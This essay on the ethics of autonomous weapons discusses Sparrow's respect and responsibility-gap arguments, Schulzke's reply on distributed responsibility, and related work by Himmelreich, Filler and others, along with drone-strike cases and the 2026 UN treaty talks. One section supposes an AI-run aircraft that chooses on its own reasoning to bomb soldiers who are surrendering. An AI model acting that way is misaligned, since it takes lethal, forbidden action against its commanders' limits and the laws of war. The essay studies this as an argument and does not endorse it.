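These objections all concern civilians, but Sparrow's deeper objection is about enemy soldiers, and it applies even if a robot hits them with perfect accuracy. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that even in war we must treat the people we attack as persons, with an attitude towards them that they could recognise. Sparrow argues that when a robot picks the target, nobody has that attitude towards the person it kills, because in a sense nobody has decided that this person should die.

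Sparrow sees a weakness in treating the robot as the killer. It may be only a tool, in which case the officer who launches it does the killing. That officer doesn't know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at map coordinates. Schulzke, who calls robots weapons in his title, could make the same reply.

Sparrow then appeals to convention. Whether an act is respectful depends partly on what people take it to mean, just as societies differ over what desecrates a corpse. Surveys have found strong public hostility to killer robots, which Sparrow reads as a widespread belief that sending a machine to kill people treats them like vermin. *Robots and respect* concludes that this is enough to justify a treaty banning the weapons. Sparrow thinks robots might tell targets apart well enough in narrow settings, at sea or against tanks, but the respect argument counts against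 using them even there.

The argument rests on convention, so it could lapse when conventions change. Simpson and Müller expect this to happen, and predict that people will get used to military robots as they got used to self-service checkouts. Artillery also kills from far away, and hardly anyone now thinks it disrespectful. They may be right, but a treaty could help preserve the present attitude.

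Heller objects that critics hold robots to a standard that modern armies gave up long ago. The people below a B-52 at 25,000 feet are as faceless to its crew as they would be to a machine, and the victims can't tell whether a person or a program released the bomb. Heller adds that a robot doesn't decide anything, since it carries out targeting rules that people wrote. The comparison with bombing shows that anyone who condemns robots for being impersonal should also condemn much of modern bombing. Some critics would accept that, and Sparrow remarks that the comparison may simply make people more uncomfortable with the older weapons. Heller concedes that those who think it wrong in itself for a machine to kill a person can't be argued out of it, but thinks most people would still choose a robot that killed fewer innocents.

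### Cheaper wars

A robot could pass every test discussed so far and still do harm by making war easier to start. This worry falls outside Schulzke's 2011 question, but Schulzke later helped test it. In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Walsh and Schulzke (2015) ran an experiment with 3,784 people in the United States. They recruited participants through an online marketplace for small jobs and paid them 40 cents each.

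Each participant read one of twelve versions of a mock news story about a planned American attack in Yemen, and about 300 people read each version. The attack would use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and its aim was to fight terrorists, stop mass killings, punish a state that threatened oil shipments, or save a government from violent overthrow. The drone stories said no American personnel would be at risk. The aircraft stories said the targets probably had no weapons that could reach a plane, and the ground troop stories didn't mention danger.

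Participants expected the fewest American casualties from drones and the most from ground troops. They supported drone attacks more than ground attacks whatever the aim, and more than attacks by piloted aircraft unless the aim was to stop mass killings. But the differences were small. Average support always lay between "somewhat disapprove" and "somewhat approve", and the gap in support between drones and ground troops was about as large as the gap between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip a closely divided public but would rarely make an unpopular war popular.

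The experiment measured one reaction to an imaginary attack. It can't show what happens after years of fighting without losses, or how leaders behave when they expect little protest. Walsh and Schulzke thought autonomy would add little to the effect, since drone pilots are already safe. This is plausible for aircraft, but less so for a robot that could search houses or walk a patrol, because those jobs still put soldiers in danger.

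Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons and thinks critics have understated it. Voters also dislike killing foreign civilians. Heller cites experiments by Robert Johns and Graeme Davies in which support for military action was lower whenever the civilian death toll was higher. A robot that spares civilians therefore removes a second reason to stay out of a war, and the better Schulzke's firing rule works, the more this objection applies. Heller still doesn't think the objection justifies a ban, because a ban would expose soldiers to avoidable danger, including those defending their own country from invasion, and the same reasoning would rule out every weapon that keeps its user safe.

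If robots halved the civilian deaths in each war, twice as many wars of the same size would cancel that gain. The worry also affects Simpson and Müller's test, which they offered only as a necessary condition, because the test assumes that human soldiers would have fought the war anyway. If a government fights only because it has robots, even a very careful robot puts its victims in more danger than they would have faced in peace.

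## Who answers for the weapon: from the 2011 article to the 2013 one

If a military robot is only a weapon, a person must answer for the people it wrongly kills, as a soldier answers for misusing a rifle. It is hard to say who that person is when the weapon is autonomous, because even the officer who launched it may not have known that the victim was there.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argued from this difficulty that such weapons should not be used at all. Schulzke's 2011 article lists the paper in its references, and Schulzke answered it in a separate article two years later.

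### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, run by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. The machine has reasons for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the attack would frighten other enemy troops. It hasn't malfunctioned or mistaken the soldiers for a threat. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should charge when a machine does it.

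The argument starts from the condition that in a just war, somebody can be held morally and legally responsible for the deaths the war causes. Sparrow thinks we owe this to our enemies as a minimum of respect, and that their relatives have a right to learn who was responsible and why. He adds the practical reason that nobody could prosecute war crimes without identifiable culprits. The condition allows for accidents, since it rules out a weapon only if using it typically leaves nobody to hold responsible.

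Sparrow then looks for someone who could be held responsible. The programmers are at fault if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets. A machine that learns from experience may also do things its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

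The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since an officer who fires artillery answers for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unreliable. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer would take the blame for the machine's decision, which becomes less fair the more autonomous the machine is.

The last candidate is the machine. To hold it responsible, Sparrow argues, we would have to be able to punish it, and punishment requires suffering that we would take as seriously as a person's. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person. An army would then gain nothing by sending it to die in place of soldiers, because its death would matter as much as theirs.

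Sparrow compares advanced weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but don't understand enough for us to punish them as adults. He expects autonomous weapons to stay in this middle position for the foreseeable future. An army could hold the commander responsible for everything the weapon does, but that would be unfair to the commander, and holding nobody responsible would be unfair to the people the weapon might kill.

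Requiring a person to approve each shot would avoid the problem for a time. Sparrow doubts that this solution would last, because battles are getting faster and enemies can jam the link between a weapon and its operator. The person approving the shot may also depend on software to identify what is in the area. A fighter pilot who sees only icons marking friend and foe can't check whether the computer has labelled them correctly.

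Sparrow's argument covers fewer machines than his paper's title suggests. It concerns machines that learn and act on their own goals, and he says the weapons then in service raised no new questions about responsibility. A robot that follows the fixed firing rule Schulzke proposed in 2011 is closer to artillery than to Sparrow's bomber. If it shoots a farmer, the cause is probably a sensor failure or a badly written rule. Modern image recognition falls somewhere in between. It has no goals of its own, but engineers train it on examples and can't predict how it will classify every scene.

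### Schulzke's reply

Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replied that armies already have a way to divide responsibility. A military hierarchy spreads decisions over several levels and limits the freedom of each. Schulzke argued that if an army uses autonomous weapons within this system, we can attribute responsibility for the weapons' actions to their creators and to their civilian and military superiors. These points come from the article's abstract, and the rest of this account is a reconstruction.

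Sparrow looks for one person who controlled the killing, but most killings in war result from several people's decisions. A private pulls the trigger in a street that a lieutenant chose, under rules of engagement that a general approved, in a war that a government decided to fight. Nobody concludes from this that no one is responsible. People at each level also act within limits. A soldier on patrol can't decide to attack a different country, and a weapon under equally tight limits has less room to do something that nobody chose to risk.

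In an invented case, a battalion commander sends an autonomous drone over a valley at night, with orders to attack anyone carrying a mortar tube. The order relies on a report that the villagers have left, but the report is nine days old and some families have come back for the harvest. The drone detects four men carrying irrigation pipes, classifies the pipes as mortar tubes, and kills the men.

The commander didn't check whether the valley was still empty, which would have been careless with a human patrol too. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter on how AI affects command, Filler (2026) compares trusting an algorithm without question to ordering fire on an unverified report, and this commander did both. The intelligence officer is responsible for leaving the date off the report.

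Higher up the chain of command, a general had approved the drone for use over farmland although the army had tested it mainly in cities. Filler describes nearly the same mistake. Software trained in cities may consistently flag ordinary rural behaviour as hostile, and whoever relied on its certification without considering the setting is then at fault. The minister who bought the drone shares the fault if the ministry rushed the tests or ignored bad results.

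The makers' share of the responsibility depends on what they disclosed. They are at fault if they knew that the drone confused pipes with mortar tubes and did not tell the army. If they warned the army, responsibility passes to the people who used the drone anyway. Sparrow himself says this of programmers who admit a system's limits.

This is an easy case for Schulzke because somebody made a mistake at every level. It would be harder if the report had been up to date and the testing thorough, but the drone had still killed the four men because of an error that no test had revealed. We could still use the hierarchy to identify who made each decision, but none of those decisions would have been bad. Dividing responsibility by rank doesn't settle this case, which is much closer to the one that worried Sparrow.

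Olsthoorn, in *Lethal Military Robots*, reaches a conclusion similar to Schulzke's but assigns responsibility first to commanders. On this view, commanders are normally responsible, and typically remain so when a robot kills wrongly, even if it acted autonomously. Designers, manufacturers and remote operators may also bear some responsibility.

### From weapon to agent

In 2011 Schulzke wrote about "robotic weapons" whose use armies had to regulate. The 2013 abstract instead describes a hypothetical army that uses autonomous weapons as "agents operating within this system". It doesn't mention the 2011 article or define "agent", so any account of how the two views fit together is an inference.

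The two articles fit together well if an agent is just something that acts on instructions within limits. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) classes autonomous weapons as "merely minimal agents", which can form beliefs, decide and act but can't be responsible for what they do. Himmelreich finds that most writers on the subject agree. Schulzke could then treat the robot as a weapon in 2011, when asking whether armies could use it within the rules, and as a minimal agent in 2013, when asking where it belonged in the chain of command.

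But the new word creates a problem that the old one didn't. A private who commits a war crime bears much of the blame, and superiors answer for what they ordered or failed to prevent. If a robot replaces the private, the superiors' shares stay the same and nobody bears the private's share. In his abstract, Schulzke assigns responsibility to creators and superiors, not to the weapon. So either these people bear more responsibility than they would for a human subordinate, or some of it falls on nobody.

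Someone who keeps to the 2011 wording can deny that any share of responsibility is missing. A guided missile that hits the wrong house isn't guilty of anything, and the people who built, approved and fired it bear all the responsibility between them. An autonomous weapon would be the same kind of thing, but more sophisticated and harder to manage. This view is simpler than the agent view, but the comparison with a missile is imperfect. Somebody chose the house or something near it as a target, while nobody chose the four men in the valley.

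The word "agent" also makes it harder for Schulzke to call the robot a mere tool in answer to the respect argument in *Robots and respect*.

Perhaps the most workable combination is to treat the robot as a weapon when assigning blame and as a subordinate when deciding how much freedom to give it. It would get narrow orders and a limited area of operation, and an officer would review its actions. This is consistent with both of Schulzke's abstracts, though neither puts it this way.

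### Can a commander answer for what nobody foresaw?

Sparrow thinks the commander lacks control because the machine chooses the target. Himmelreich replies that the commander controls something else, namely the risk.

On Himmelreich's definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is some order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations in which the commander gave the order, and in none in which the commander didn't. For example, a commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound at a set time controls the bombing.

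Suppose the order is instead to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets. The commander doesn't control which truck, if any, the weapon attacks, but does control whether people in the region face the risk of an attack, because without the order the weapon would stay on the ground.

Himmelreich argues that this is enough control for responsibility. A killer might use a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which of them dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

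Unlike the killer, the commander may not mean harm, so Himmelreich adds the example of a mountain rescue. An injured climber will die without help, and the head of the rescue service sends rangers although everyone knows the attempt is risky. The climber and one ranger die. The head of the service may have done nothing blameworthy but still has to explain the decision, and may owe an apology. Himmelreich calls this being answerable. A commander whose well-tested drone kills four farmers would be answerable in the same way, and would also be blameworthy if the decision to send it was negligent or reckless.

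This meets a good part of Sparrow's argument. The farmers' relatives could question a person who could explain why the risk seemed worth taking. It is also fairer to the commander, who answers for taking the risk and not for the machine's choice. But it seems too little for Sparrow's original case, in which a machine deliberately massacres prisoners. An explanation and an apology from an officer who had acted reasonably would not do what a war crimes trial is meant to do.

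Himmelreich considers the objection that the commander couldn't have known. But it is trivially easy to foresee that some mistakes will happen, and armies test new weapons and tell commanders how often those weapons fail.

How much a person can foresee also depends on rank. Suppose tests suggest one wrongful attack in every 500 missions. A lieutenant who launches a single mission faces a 0.2% chance of one and could fairly be surprised. A colonel who orders 250 missions has about a 39% chance of at least one. A general who authorises 5,000 should expect about ten, and can't call them unforeseeable. If responsibility follows control over risk, then a good deal of it should fall near the top of Schulzke's hierarchy. Himmelreich (2019) doesn't go this far, but assumes that each level controls a separate domain and leaves open what difference a complex organisation makes.

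These figures mean little if the weapon behaves differently in the field than in tests. Filler answers that the fault then lies in using the weapon at all. The law of war requires commanders to reasonably foresee a weapon's effects, so they may not use a system they can't reliably understand in the setting where they plan to use it. For this reason, a simpler weapon may be the better choice. Filler and Sparrow would both keep a truly unpredictable machine out of battle, but Filler thinks people would be to blame if an army used one anyway.

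Filler uses the example of an American warship's captain, who loses command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. The navy removes captains who haven't built a crew that can act responsibly without them. The comparison works less well for a battalion commander, who can't retrain a drone as a captain trains a crew. The drone's makers and the officials who bought it can have it changed, which is a reason to hold them responsible too, as Schulzke does.

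Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, do not require a person to have control in order to be responsible. They agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose that a person of high enough standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do, even if this agreement is the person's only causal link to the robots' actions. They call this a "blank check". In return, the person gets the prestige of the office.

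Consent removes much of the unfairness to the officer but does less for the victims. Sparrow thought relatives should learn both who was responsible and why the person died, and an officer who had merely accepted responsibility in advance could tell them only who was responsible. This arrangement might also make everyone else in the chain less careful, because someone else has agreed to take the blame.

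### When many people share the blame

People who share responsibility for an act can each be fully responsible for it. If two people push a third off a roof, each is guilty of murder. The valley case is different because each person's fault was minor. Nobody would normally call an undated report or a hasty approval a war crime, though together they contributed to the deaths of four men, so a court that judges each person separately might convict no one.

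In Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026), Filler starts from the victims, whose right to a remedy depends on holding someone accountable. The article argues that autonomous weapons obscure a commander's responsibility by dividing up the decision, and Filler expects this to favour senior people. In what Filler calls a "moral car wash", leaders can plead that they lacked knowledge or control, so the blame falls on those below them, including operators who had no practical chance to intervene.

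Human-controlled strikes can also end with nobody punished. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted the strike was a tragic mistake, but its investigation found no violation of the law. Two senior commanders recommended that nobody be punished, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved their recommendation in December. People had chosen the target, so machine autonomy can't explain the lack of punishment. Schulzke relies on the military hierarchy to distribute responsibility, but in this case the hierarchy also decided whether to enforce it.

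Schulzke could fairly answer that the 2013 argument concerns who is responsible, not whether armies punish them. But Sparrow wanted someone to be responsible partly so that prosecutions would be possible, and commanders have little reason to be careful if nobody enforces their responsibility. Better records may help. Filler points out that software can log the information it considered and the options it rejected, often more objectively than a soldier could recall them. Investigators of the valley strike could use such a log to find out who relied on the old report, though somebody would still have to act on the findings.

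Strict enforcement may also discourage officers from using a robot that would have spared civilians, if they expect blame for its mistakes but none for failing to use it. Filler would hold an officer responsible for that choice too, if the robot was known to be more discriminating than the alternative.

Writers disagree about how much the question of responsibility matters. The legal scholar Marta Bo, replying to Heller's defence of autonomous weapons, disputes that mistakes in war will always leave gaps in accountability, whether or not AI causes them. Simpson and Müller, who judge robots by the risk they impose on civilians, deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question.

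### What governments have agreed

Governments have accepted in general terms that people must answer for autonomous weapons. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts specific weapons, endorsed eleven guiding principles for autonomous weapons. The principles rule out transferring accountability to machines and call for a responsible chain of human command and control. This is close to Schulzke's view, but the principles aren't binding and don't specify how makers, ministers and commanders should divide responsibility.

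Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, describes how an attempt to start negotiating a binding treaty failed on 21 November 2026. More than 100 states wanted new law, and a group of seven, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pressed to negotiate it within a year. But all 128 parties to the convention must agree, and an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections. The conference instead asked countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

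The United States also opposed stronger terms, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will go on until 2028. Until countries agree on more, a court judging a strike like the one in the valley would have to use the existing law of command responsibility. That law holds commanders responsible for crimes they failed to prevent their subordinates from committing, and it is unclear how to apply it when the subordinate is a machine that can't commit a crime.
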